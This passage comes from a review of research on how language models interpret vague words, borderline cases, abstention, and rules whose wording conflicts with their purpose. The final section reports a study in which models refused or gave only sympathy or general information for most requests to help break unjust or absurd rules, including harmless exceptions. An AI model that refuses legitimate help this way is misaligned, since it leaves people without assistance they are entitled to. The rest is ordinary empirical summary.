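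They report that models were closer to people on the exact expressions, the reverse of the expected pattern. Their group averages clearly support this only for the GPT models, whose thresholds differed from people's by an average of 0.157 for "many" and 0.067 for "more than half". The open instruction-tuned models were closer to people on "many", with an average difference of 0.161, than on "more than half", at 0.309.

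People's threshold for "many" stayed at about the same share of the total whether there were 50 objects or 900, but the models' thresholds for the vague words tended to fall as the total rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been partly using a fixed number as the cutoff. If a model calls anything over 100 "many", its threshold is 50% of 200 objects but only 10% of 1,000. A speaker can legitimately use the word this way, for example to say that many people came without knowing how many were invited, but these questions stated the total, and the people answering them took it into account.

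Wong and colleagues tested similar words on photographs. They showed 1,089 pictures, each containing 2 to 100 objects of one kind, to 203 people, who used a slider to rate the accuracy of statements such as "There are many apples in the image". The statements used "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no such word. The 20,300 ratings depended mostly on the number of objects, and much less on the objects' real-life size or how much of the picture they filled. Together with differences between participants and between kinds of object, these features explained about half of the variation in ratings.

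The researchers then tested five models that take images as well as text. They measured the probability each model gave each statement as a reply to "How would you describe the amount of apples in the image?", asked the models to rate each statement from 0 to 100, and had them choose among all the statements in a multiple-choice question. The table shows the correlation between people's ratings for "many" and the models' probabilities for two of these methods.

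| Model | Probability of the statement | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Molmo | −0.17 | 0.28 |
| InstructBLIP | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Molmo's probabilities had a slight negative correlation with people's ratings when the researchers scored the statement as a reply, but its answers agreed moderately with those ratings when it had to choose from a list. When asked for ratings, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP mostly failed to give a number, and the other three models mostly gave ratings at the ends of the scale. The two LLaVA models treated "some" as accurate for any number of apples, perhaps because they read it as "at least some", while people's ratings for "some" fell as the number of apples increased. The match in the first column also depended on the question mentioning the amount. When the researchers asked only "How would you describe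 the image?", the pattern changed for most of the models and no longer resembled people's.

Wong and colleagues conclude that a model's judgment of whether a word like "many" fits does not rest on the probabilities that determine its use of the word. A model might therefore describe a car park as having "many" spaces and, if asked, deny that the word fits. The models were fairly small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and it is an open question how much of the inconsistency larger models share.

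### From "slightly" to "drastically"

Degree words such as "very" and "slightly" move the threshold of the word they modify. To handle them, a model must know how words are ordered on a scale, for instance that "hot" is stronger than "warm", but the order alone does not determine where one word stops applying and the next begins. Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, found that GPT-4 and several older models had learned much about this order but were worse at predicting what people infer from a weaker word. People who hear that rain is "likely" tend to conclude that it is not certain, but people who hear that a film is "good" do not usually conclude that it is not excellent.

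*MASP*, a 2025 dataset by Gao, Ding and Liu, tests the thresholds in English and Chinese. Each item states that a 120-centimetre plant is tall and an 80-centimetre plant is short, then asks whether it follows that a plant of some other height, from 60 to 140 centimetres, is tall, "very tall" or "slightly tall". Gao, Ding and Liu tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and collected comparison data from 120 people.

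Words that strengthen an adjective, such as "very" and "extremely", raised the threshold for both models and people. The two groups differed on words that weaken it, such as "relatively". People's agreement rose with height, peaked near 110 centimetres and then fell, because a very tall plant is no longer "relatively tall". The models' agreement kept rising, so they accepted such descriptions even for the tallest plants. In English, the correlation between GPT-4o's answers and people's was 0.82 for "very" and 0.70 for "slightly".

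Part of that gap may come from how the questions were asked. The models judged one height at a time, but people gave a range by completing the sentence "A slightly tall plant is between __ and __ cm". The second blank prompts people to give an upper limit. Someone asked whether a 140 cm plant is slightly tall might say yes, taking the phrase to mean "at least slightly tall". The comparison would be cleaner if people and models had answered the same question.

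*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* examines how a model acts on a word, whereas the researchers in the previous two tests asked about words. Claude Haiku 4.5 controlled how a group of workers divided its time among three tasks. It received an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set a number. The author tried ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", in 6,620 runs, half at temperature 0 and half at 0.7.

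When the instruction did not mention the current share, the ten words produced only five different typical values at temperature 0. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50% of working time, while "drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70%. "Moderately" led to 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model took it as a call for restraint. Some of the words may have produced the same value because information was missing, since the right number for "slightly more" depends on the current share.

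Other prompts stated the current share, and in those the choice of word made more difference when the share was low. From a starting point of 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to values about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. From 50%, the gap was 5 points, and from 75%, all ten words led to 80%. Across all the starting points, the current share accounted for about ten times as much of the variation as the word did. At starting points up to 25%, however, the word mattered about five times as much as the share, while between 32% and 75%, the share mattered about 14 times as much as the word.

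This dependence on the starting point is reasonable in itself, since an increase that is substantial from 5% is impossible from 95%, and a person would adjust too. The model's behaviour near the limit is harder to defend. From 89%, it made small increases for every word up to "moderately". For "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it made no change in any of the 30 runs for each word at temperature 0, and usually explained that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" led to no change in 29 of 30 runs, but "drastically", which most people would treat as a near-synonym, led to an increase in 28 of 30, typically to about 91%.

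The study tests one model on one artificial task, and it covers only increases. Without figures from people, it cannot show whether the model distinguishes less between the weaker words than English speakers do, since many people may also mean the same thing by "slightly" and "marginally". The model's different treatment of "drastically" and "dramatically" is a problem either way, because a user has no reason to expect only one of them to change the allocation.

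## Whether a model can say that a case is undecided

A park keeper deciding whether a bicycle is a vehicle can say yes, say no, or say that the rule does not settle the matter. Most of the experiments described so far did not let models give the third answer, because they asked for a yes or no, a rating or a number.

### Three reasons to withhold a verdict

The keeper may simply lack a fact. If a visitor reports "something with wheels" on the path, nobody can apply the rule until someone goes to see what it is.

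A word or question may also have more than one meaning. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one, so the sensible response is to ask which film the speaker means.

The keeper knows the facts about the bicycle and the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", but these don't settle the case, so someone has to decide. Cases can remain unclear even after a rule specifies which meaning of a word it uses. "Harmful" may refer to harm to the body, feelings or reputation, and a rule that specifies emotional harm still leaves cases in which it is unclear whether the harm is enough.

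Missing facts and unsettled boundaries are easy to confuse because both lead people to say "I can't tell you". *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2016) offers a way to tell them apart. We learn roughly how tall Ethel is if we hear that she is borderline short, but we learn nothing about her height if we hear that nobody knows whether she is short.

A yes-or-no format hides why a case is undecided. Suppose a model answers each of three questions 100 times: whether an unseen object is a vehicle, whether Johansson voiced the snake, and whether a bicycle is a vehicle. If it says yes about 50 times to each, the even split doesn't show that the user should find out what the object is in the first case, specify the film in the second, and decide whether bicycles count as vehicles in the third.

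Adding a third answer, such as "undecided," helps only if it covers the cases a rule leaves open. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) labels a statement "neither" when a model's knowledge doesn't strongly support either the statement or its negation. That definition covers missing facts. A model could pass a test based on it by admitting when it lacks facts, and still give confident verdicts on borderline cases, such as whether a bicycle is a vehicle.

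### How people describe borderline cases

Many philosophers have thought it obvious that nobody could correctly call a man "tall and not tall". Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, tested how ordinary speakers judge such sentences. He showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square, ranging from far apart to touching. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). One sentence was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", and another used the form "neither is nor isn't".

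Agreement was low at both ends and higher in the middle, where the average reached 4.1. That average understates how willing students were to agree, because they differed on which pair was borderline. Most students gave at least one pair a 6 or 7. For 76 students, the ratings rose to a peak and then fell, while only 14 rejected the sentence completely for every pair.

Perhaps the students took "near" in two slightly different senses, so they were not agreeing to a contradiction. To test this, Ripley included sentences that use the word only once, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square", and students accepted those too. This is evidence against the idea that "near" works like "you", which can refer to two different people only if the speaker says it twice. It doesn't rule out the subtler view that the word keeps its meaning while the things it applies to change.

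The results also fit poorly with the usual degree theory, in which "A and B" is only as true as the less true of A and B. If "the circle is near" is true to degree *v*, its negation is true to degree 1 − *v*, so the contradiction that joins them is true to degree 0.5 at most. Ratings of 6 and 7 look too high for a sentence that is at most half true, although a rating of agreement may not measure a degree of truth.

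Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, found much less tolerance for contradictions. They asked 350 students at the University of Calgary to imagine a woman, Susan, who is somewhere between clearly rich and clearly not rich. Half of the students got "heavy" instead of "rich". The six possible answers distinguished a borderline case from an unknown one. The table gives the number of students who chose each answer, with both words combined.

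| Answer | "Susan is rich" | "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" | "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28 | 66 | 113 |
| False | 70 | 195 | 137 |
| Not true, but also not false | 104 | 28 | 34 |
| Partially true and partially false | 76 | 30 | 35 |
| Both true and false | 30 | 21 | 19 |
| True or false, but I don't know which | 42 | 10 | 12 |

Only 98 of the 350 students (28%) called the sentence "Susan is rich" true or false. With a yes-or-no question, the other 72% could not have given the answer they preferred. 12% chose the answer that fits epistemicism, that there is a fact about whether she is rich but they don't know it. Supervaluationists hold that "either rich or not rich" is true even of borderline cases, but 39% of the students called it false. One supervaluationist reply is that people hear the sentence as "either definitely rich or definitely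 not rich".

Only 19% of the students called "rich and not rich" true. Serchuk and colleagues contrast this with a study by Alxatib and Pelletier, in which more than 44% of participants described a borderline man in a picture as "tall and not tall". They suspect it matters whether people see the case or read about it. Language models usually get a written description, so the Calgary figures are probably the better comparison.

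Forcing an answer can also distort the results. In an earlier Italian study, researchers asked some people for the smallest height that makes a man tall and others for the greatest height at which he is not tall. Serchuk and colleagues repeated the study in Canada and got average answers of 182.5 and 177.3 centimetres, which leaves a gap. When they removed an ambiguity from the questions, the averages became 166.9 and 173.5, so the heights counted as tall and not tall overlapped. Some participants left the blanks empty or wrote that the question was absurd.

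### When only some of the patients improved

Sentences about a group, such as "the patients improved", also show whether a model will use a third answer besides true and false. Suppose five patients took a drug and three improved. "The patients improved" isn't true, since two did not, but "the patients didn't improve" isn't true either, since three did. On the standard account in linguistics, "the patients improved" is true if all of them did, false if none did, and otherwise neither, which is called a truth-value gap. "All the patients improved" has no such gap and is false in this case.

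Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, wrote 100 scenarios of this kind and tested seven small open models from 2024 or earlier, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. The prompt told the model that it was a strict logician and should answer "True", "False" or "Neither" using only the text and no common-sense assumptions. It defined "Neither" as the answer for a sentence that the text makes neither clearly true nor clearly false.

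Across the models, the answer was "Neither" in 40% of cases for the positive sentence and 8% for the negated one, which the models called false in 84% of cases. They answered "Neither" to both sentences, as the standard account requires, in 5% of scenarios on average, and the best model, Gemma 2, did so in 15%. The models almost always judged the versions with "all" and "not all" correctly, so these results don't come from misreading how many patients improved.

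Nakshbandi and colleagues did not test people but relied on earlier work, in which adults often judged both sentences to be neither completely true nor completely false. In another experiment, which allowed only acceptance or rejection, 23 of 25 adults rejected both sentences. Scored that way, the models would look much like adults, since they rejected both sentences in 61% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. The difference between models and adults appears only when "Neither" is available.

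Changing the prompt did not reliably help. When the researchers explained the rule for such sentences, Yi-1.5 gave "Neither" to both sentences in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, but Llama 3.1 called both false in 99%, up from 54%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, no model gave "Neither" to both sentences in more than 3% of scenarios. In 92% of the explanations for calling the positive sentence false, the model had restated it as a claim about all the members of the group. The step-by-step prompt mentioned "all, some, or none", which may have encouraged the restatement.

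The comparison with adults would be stronger if the adults had read the same prompt. Someone told to act as a strict logician might well call both sentences false. It is also unclear whether the much larger models of 2026 make the same mistake.

This gap resembles vagueness, because in both cases a speaker may know all the facts and still decline to say yes or no. But the patients' case has a stated rule for when the answer is "neither", so a researcher can mark answers right or wrong. Replacing "the" with "all" also removes the gap, while no similar rewording settles the bicycle case. The two overlap a little, because people accept "the patients improved" despite a few exceptions, and it is vague how many exceptions are too many. The models also accepted the positive sentence more often when all but one member of the group had the property (25%) than when about half did (9%).

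### Settling what the rule left open

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, by Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, examines what happens when a model has to label an undecided case. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a word has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what the word should mean. The term also covers vague words. A moderation policy may define "harmful content" carefully and still not settle whether a particular post is harmful enough to remove. If a model must answer "remove" or "keep", it makes that choice itself, but its answer appears to follow from the policy.

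When a model gives a doubtful case a clean label, the user can't see that the case was doubtful or which of its features made it so. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour call this "loss of residuals". In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen library books under a law against depictions of "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a classic borderline case under such a rule, and that a yes or no answer would conceal this.

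People and institutions also settle doubtful cases, but the argument is that models do so more cheaply and at a greater scale, that users may be more inclined to treat a model's answer as final, and that there is usually no named person to appeal to. Agreement between models would not remove the worry, because it could make a choice look like the only possible reading.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour present their work as conceptual and run no experiment, so their evidence is limited. The Iowa case shows that a district used a model to apply a vague legal term, but it doesn't show that doubtful books were treated worse than librarians would have treated them. Another of their examples is a US tax service that asks people fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense is "necessary". The service is not a language model, which suggests that part of the problem comes from the question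 format and would remain with any software that used it. To show that models make things worse, researchers would have to compare people who consult a model with people who consult a colleague or a dictionary, and count how many interpretations each group considers.

There are also good reasons to require a verdict. The keeper must either let the bicycle in or turn it away, and making the cyclist wait for a decision keeps the bicycle out. A court can't leave an insurance claim undecided. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour themselves accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful.

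But a model that has to decide a case can still describe it accurately. Courts often read an unclear term in an insurance policy in the customer's favour, because the insurer wrote it. A judge can use that tie-breaker only after finding that the term is unclear. If a model reports that "landscaping" plainly covers a trampoline, or plainly doesn't, the judge may never reach that finding. A model could instead report that the case is borderline and then apply whatever default the rule-maker has chosen.

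### Letting a model abstain or pass the case on

Some systems can already do more than answer yes or no. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) proposes a model that can act, block or defer, because a forced yes or no can hide doubt in cases an operator would rather review. Having such an option doesn't mean a model uses it well, and most tests of how well models use it rely on questions that have right answers.

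*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets out the usual reasoning. With a confidence threshold τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p*(1 − τ) − (1 − *p*)τ = *p* − τ

so the model should answer only when *p* is above τ. At a threshold of 0.85, answering with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.05 points on average, and answering with a 70% chance loses 0.15.

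This reasoning is hard to apply to a bicycle. If neither yes nor no is correct, *p* is 0 and the model should always abstain. If the researcher counts the majority's answer as correct, a model that knows that 60% of people say yes can be almost certain of being marked correct, so the rule rewards it for always giving a confident verdict, even though people disagree about the case.

Models do not follow such rules well even with factual questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested 12 versions of open models at a stated threshold of 0.75, and all of them scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time. The wording of the instructions mattered more than the threshold. The models abstained on 9% of questions when the prompt included a request to be brief, on 24% when it stated the penalties in points, and on 55% when it permitted them to abstain but named no threshold.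 A model's rate of "undecided" answers on borderline cases could depend just as much on the prompt.

A model may also recognise that a question is open and still answer it. Tang and colleagues cite a finding by Su and Cardie that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked directly, but answer it anyway in ordinary use.

A model can also pass doubtful cases to someone else. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) tested a system that passes questions from a small model to a larger one and then to human experts. It did better than a single model on three sets of questions, but not on a fourth, medical set. A borderline case has no hidden answer for the expert to supply. If 60% of people would call a bicycle a vehicle, one reviewer may well give the minority verdict. Escalation does add a person who can give reasons for the decision and take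 responsibility for it.

The system also has to identify which cases to pass on to people. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a moderation process that gives a model several paraphrases of the same policy and sends a case to the people who write the policy if the verdicts differ. This would catch cases where the verdict changes with the wording, but it would miss cases like the toy car in the invented table earlier, which Model 1 called a vehicle 90% of the time under both wordings, although most people disagreed.

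*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether models that carry out tasks refrain from acting when they should. It leaves abstention under a stated policy and a comparison with people to future work. A test for rules could use three versions of one case: an unidentified object in the park, a rule containing a word with two meanings, and a fully described bicycle. Researchers would record whether the model asks for the missing fact, asks which meaning applies, or reports that the rule leaves the case open. People could answer the same questions, and researchers would not have to decide beforehand whether a bicycle is a vehicle.

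## The wording of a rule against its purpose

Suppose a restaurant puts up a sign, "No dogs permitted", to prevent interruptions by unruly pets. A blind customer who brings a guide dog has done what the sign forbids, yet many people would hesitate to say that he broke the rule. They hesitate because the rule's text, which is what it literally says, conflicts with its purpose, which is what the restaurant wanted it to achieve. The wording isn't vague here, since a guide dog is clearly a dog. Fuller's question to Hart about the military truck on a pedestal raised the same conflict.

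Experimenters study conflicts between a rule's wording and its purpose with a two-by-two design. They write four versions of a vignette, a short scenario that participants judge. In the four versions, a customer violates only the rule's wording, only its purpose, both or neither.

| Customer | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Joe brings an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
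| Bill brings a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| Steve has dinner with colleagues | No | No |

Joe and Steve are easy cases on any view. Only Derek and Bill show whether a person is applying the rule's text or its purpose, since someone applying the text would find against Derek and someone applying the purpose would find against Bill.

The vignettes come from *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023). In one of the paper's experiments, law students in Ireland read about four other rules, including a speed limit, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that someone had violated the rule. When the rule had a decent purpose, the average rating was 6.25 for people who broke the rule's text and defeated its purpose, 4.55 for those who broke only the text, 3.96 for those who defeated only the purpose, and 1.62 for those who did neither.

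Researchers summarise such results as two effects. The effect of the text is the difference that breaking it makes, averaged over cases where the purpose is respected and cases where it is defeated: ((4.55 − 1.62) + (6.25 − 3.96)) / 2 = 2.61 points. The effect of the purpose, calculated the same way, is 2.02 points. The gap between the two effects always equals the gap between the text-only and purpose-only averages, here 0.59 points. So when researchers report that people give more weight to the text, they mean that people rate cases like Derek's as worse violations than cases like Bill's.

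People's verdicts also depend on moral judgment. When Flanagan and colleagues gave the same rules an evil purpose, such as a king's wish to amuse himself at his subjects' expense, defeating the purpose raised the ratings by only 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant. In another experiment, which included a dog rule, the average rating for people who broke only the text was 2.60 if they were otherwise blameless and 4.37 if they had also done something bad unrelated to the rule, such as carrying the dog in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation.

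*Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes another way to measure the influence of a rule's text and purpose. Participants saw two possible vehicles at a time. Depending on the condition, they chose the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of a sign reading "no vehicles in the park", or the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influenced the judgments about violations.

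### Vignettes written after the training cutoff

Researchers had already found that language models' verdicts on such vignettes correlate highly with people's. But the vignettes were online before the models' training data was collected, so the models might have memorised them along with the published results. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tried to rule this out with five experiments on 13 models, reported in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*.

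For Study 1A, the researchers wrote new vignettes to match the old ones. In one, a restaurant has a sign that says "Dogs are forbidden", which is meant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. Vicky brings a noisy dog, Louis a well-behaved service dog and Paula a squawking parrot, while Josh takes a friend to lunch. The other vignettes had rules about vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. The researchers had finished collecting answers by January 2025, and the latest training cutoff among the models was May 2024.

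The participants were 115 people recruited online and 240 runs of each of four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. Each person or run rated all 16 cases in either the old or the new set. The researchers excluded more than a quarter of GPT-4o's answers, mostly because it failed a question checking that participants were paying attention.

The text of a rule and its purpose both affected the verdicts of people and of every model, in both the old and the new vignettes. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new vignettes, where its effect was 2.78 points, down from 3.08. Nunes and colleagues had predicted no difference. The effect of the text also fell in all four models, from a range of 3.08–4.2 points to 2.62–3.54, while the effect of the purpose rose.

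A model that had only memorised answers to the published vignettes could not have produced sensible verdicts on the new ones, so the experiment is good evidence against memorisation. Nunes and colleagues are less convincing when they take the shared shift away from the text as a sign that the models pick up differences too subtle to put into words. The shift in people was small (p = 0.036), as the researchers acknowledge. The four models all moved together, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and a single observation would match the direction of the human shift half the time by chance. The shift may also have an obvious cause. A squawking parrot fits a rule against noisy pets more exactly than a naughty monkey fits a rule against unruly ones, and any reader who compares the customer with the stated purpose would respond to that difference.

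The new vignettes also use the old rules. Philosophers and lawyers have written about vehicles in parks for decades, and a model may have read many of their arguments. Study 1A shows that models can apply what they learned to new wording and new customers, but not how they handle a rule that nobody has discussed.

### Why models vary less than people

When a hundred people answer a question about Derek, their answers spread across the scale, but when one model answers it a hundred times, its answers usually cluster together. Part of the difference may be due to temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into each answer. Earlier researchers had set it to zero, left it at the default or chosen a value arbitrarily.

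Nunes and colleagues instead chose the temperature at which the variation in each model's answers most closely matched the variation in people's. For each of the 16 old cases, they calculated the standard deviation of the human ratings, which measures their spread. They collected ten answers per case from each model at each of ten temperatures and kept the temperature at which the model's 16 standard deviations came closest to the human ones. It was 0.4 for Claude 3, 0.9 for Gemini, 1.0 for Llama and 1.8 for GPT-4o.

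The models' ratings still varied less than people's. The average standard deviation was 1.16 for people, about 0.7 for Gemini and Llama, and just under 0.6 for Claude 3 and GPT-4o. Only Claude 3 and GPT-4o differed significantly from people. For some vignettes, some models gave the same rating every time.

Raising the temperature cannot do much in such cases. Suppose a model's score for the rating 7 is 8 points higher than its score for 6, with the other ratings much further behind. At a temperature of 1, it will answer 6 about three times in 10,000. At 1.8, it will answer 6 about once in 85, and its ratings will have a standard deviation of about 0.1. A higher temperature would eventually spread the answers more, but it would also scatter them in cases like Joe's, where people agree.

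People disagree about Derek because some care more about rules and others more about purposes, so a person who is strict about the guide dog is probably strict about new shoes too. Temperature randomizes each answer separately, so it would not reproduce that pattern even if the standard deviations matched exactly. The calibration was also rough, because a standard deviation based on ten answers is typically off by about a quarter.

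### Other prompts and a reversed scale

The agreement in Study 1A might have depended on the particular prompt. In Study 1B, Nunes and colleagues gave the same vignettes to four newer models (Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3) with four system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the question. Two prompts only told the model that it was a participant in a study, and two added detailed instructions about the answer format. The researchers also reversed the scale in half of the runs, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" and 7 "strongly disagree". A model that had simply learned to answer 6 or 7 whenever someone violates a rule's text would get the reversed scale wrong.

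The prompts and the direction of the scale changed the ratings, but text and purpose affected them in every condition, and text always had the larger effect. Nunes and colleagues compared the average rating for each case with the human average. Across the combinations of prompt, scale and vignette set, the median correlation was about 0.91 and the lowest, for GPT-5 Mini, was 0.775. Correlations were higher for the new vignettes than for the old ones, the opposite of what memorisation would predict, although the new vignettes were also online by then.

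These figures leave out many runs. The researchers stopped a run whenever the model failed to give a valid answer to the attention question, and Gemini 3 Flash produced only 18,714 of a possible 30,560 ratings. The stability was also found in vignettes where it is obvious whether someone broke the text of the rule, so we can't infer from it how a change of prompt affects verdicts on less settled wording, such as disputed terms in insurance policies.

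### Instructions about time

People lean more towards a rule's purpose when they have to answer quickly. Flanagan and colleagues had people decide whether someone had broken a rule, either within four seconds or only after a forced delay. According to figures quoted by Nunes and colleagues, breaking the text raised the share of "yes" answers by 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after the delay, while defeating the purpose raised it by 39 and 24. Cases that broke only the text therefore drew 9 points more "yes" answers than cases that defeated only the purpose when people hurried, and about 42 points more when they had to wait. Flanagan and colleagues attribute this to an initial moral reaction that people can override when they have time to reflect.

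Nunes and colleagues had the models reply with a single token, so a model did the same amount of computing whether the prompt ended with a reminder that it had only four seconds to answer or that it must reflect for 15 seconds. They reasoned that a model that repeats patterns from its training data might copy the shift people show under time pressure, whereas one that has learned the concept should ignore the reminder.

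Study 2A gave the four models from Study 1A the old vignettes with these reminders. The reminders did not affect the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of text-only cases judged to break the rule was 54% when the model was told to hurry and 70% when it was told to reflect. For Claude 3, the share rose from 89% to 98%. People shift in the same direction. But in purpose-only cases, Gemini's answers hardly changed, and Claude 3 answered "yes" less often when told to hurry (18%) than when told to reflect (24%), the opposite of what people do.

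In Study 2B, all four newer models responded to the reminders. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted as people do, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave the purpose more weight after the instruction to reflect. These shifts often appeared or disappeared depending on the system prompt or on which numbers stood for "yes" and "no", while the effects of text and purpose persisted across these changes.

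Nunes and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on memorisation, and call for tests within model families. Their results fit this idea poorly. Llama 3.2, which has 90 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ignored the reminders. Qwen 3, which has 235 billion but uses only about 22 billion at a time, did not.

It is also doubtful that ignoring the reminder shows competence. In Study 2B, the system prompts told the models to act as participants in a study, so a model that answers as a hurried participant would is arguably following that instruction. The researchers rightly distinguish matching people from applying a concept well, but the distinction makes their conclusion hard to refute, because they count agreement with people as evidence of competence in Study 1 and disagreement as evidence of it in Study 2.

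### More or less reasoning

Some recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much effort they put into it. Changing that setting comes closer to giving a model more time. In Study 3, Nunes and colleagues collected 60 runs at low, medium and high effort from each of five models available by early July 2026: GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The prompts did not mention time.

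The effort setting made no detectable difference to three of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text less weight as effort increased, with the text's effect falling from 0.79 at low effort to 0.76 at medium and 0.69 at high. GPT-OSS found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low, and the size of the drop depended on whether the case broke the text, the purpose or both. Nunes and colleagues describe these results as a trend towards purpose. People who have more time move towards the text instead.

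The researchers conclude that most models apply rules fluently, without needing to deliberate. But a higher effort setting does not guarantee more deliberation. In a few extra runs where the researchers saved the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 produced any in only 3 of 24 answers at high effort. Raising the setting may have made little difference because the model often did not reason at all. The reasoning they read tended to stick to the rule's wording, even in cases where someone had violated only its purpose.

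### Is this mastery of a concept?

Nunes and colleagues infer from the five experiments that language models have a general competence in applying rules, which they call conceptual mastery. Their evidence is that the models' verdicts carry over to new vignettes, respond to both text and purpose, and hold up under changes of prompt, scale and reasoning effort, which is more than people need to credit a child with understanding a rule.

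The agreement with people's averages is less impressive than a correlation of 0.91 suggests, because the design includes Joe and Steve. The table compares the law students' averages for decent rules with the scores of three invented judges. One considers only the text, one considers only the purpose, and one starts at 1 and adds 3 points if the person violates the text and 3 if the person violates the purpose.

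| Case | People | Text judge | Purpose judge | Counting judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks both | 6.25 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Breaks only the text | 4.55 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Defeats only the purpose | 3.96 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Does neither | 1.62 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

A judge who ignores purposes reaches a correlation of 0.79, and the counting judge's correlation is almost perfect. Simple judges would do somewhat worse on real sets of vignettes, because those contain several rules and people do not treat all rules alike. Still, a judge can reach a high correlation by noticing little more than that breaking both the wording and the purpose is worse than breaking one, and that breaking one is worse than breaking neither.

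The vignettes make this easy to notice because they state the rule's purpose and describe the dog as "noisy" or "well behaved". Working out how such a description bears on a stated purpose takes reading skill, but it leaves out much of what makes rules hard to apply. Outside an experiment, a rule often has no stated purpose, or has two that conflict. The restaurant vignettes also include no borderline cases of a dog. A model could give sensible answers about Derek and Bill and have no stable view on whether a bicycle, or the robot that carries parcels through the park, is a vehicle.

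Moral blame would make a better test, since it lies outside the two-by-two design. Researchers could write new vignettes in which the guide dog's owner is either considerate or cruel. The counting judge would rate both owners the same, while people would probably be harsher on the cruel one, judging by Flanagan and colleagues. Someone would still have to decide what the concept of a rule requires. If cruelty to a dog has no bearing on whether its owner broke a rule about restaurants, the counting judge is right and people are making a mistake.

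### Helping someone break only the letter

A model that says Derek did nothing wrong may still refuse to help him get the dog past the door. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examined 1,290 model-written requests for help with breaking rules. Most involved a good reason not to obey: the rule was unjust or absurd, the authority had no right to impose it, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user's situation justified an exception. The rest were controls with sound rules.

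The requests went to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, and GPT-5.4 classified the replies. The models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests where there was a good reason not to obey the rule, compared with 4.2% of the control requests. For the other 75.4% of the first group, they refused outright or offered only sympathy, general information or alternatives. Many of the requests called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a lock, but the models also declined 59.6% of those that did not.

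The models considered the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of their replies, but often declined anyway. That share is probably too high, because human reviewers who checked the classifications found that GPT-5.4 too readily credited models with considering the reasons. Pattison and colleagues did not ask people what they would do, so the results cannot show whether models are more reluctant than a human adviser.

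The GPT-5.4 models helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests where there was a good reason to break the rule, while Grok 4 helped with 58%. But Grok 4 also helped with 33.5% of the control requests. This gap of 24.5 points is close to the average of 20.3 for all the models, so Grok 4 was mainly more willing to help people break rules, whether or not there was a good reason.

Cases like Derek's are one of the 13 kinds of justified exception in the collection. One example of this kind is a parent who wants to bring a child's motorised wheelchair into a park where the rule says "no vehicles allowed". Models helped with 22.7% of requests across all 13 kinds, the lowest rate for any of the four groups of reasons. The other kinds include civil disobedience, emergencies and harmless jaywalking, so this figure doesn't show how the models treated requests that break a rule's wording but not its purpose.

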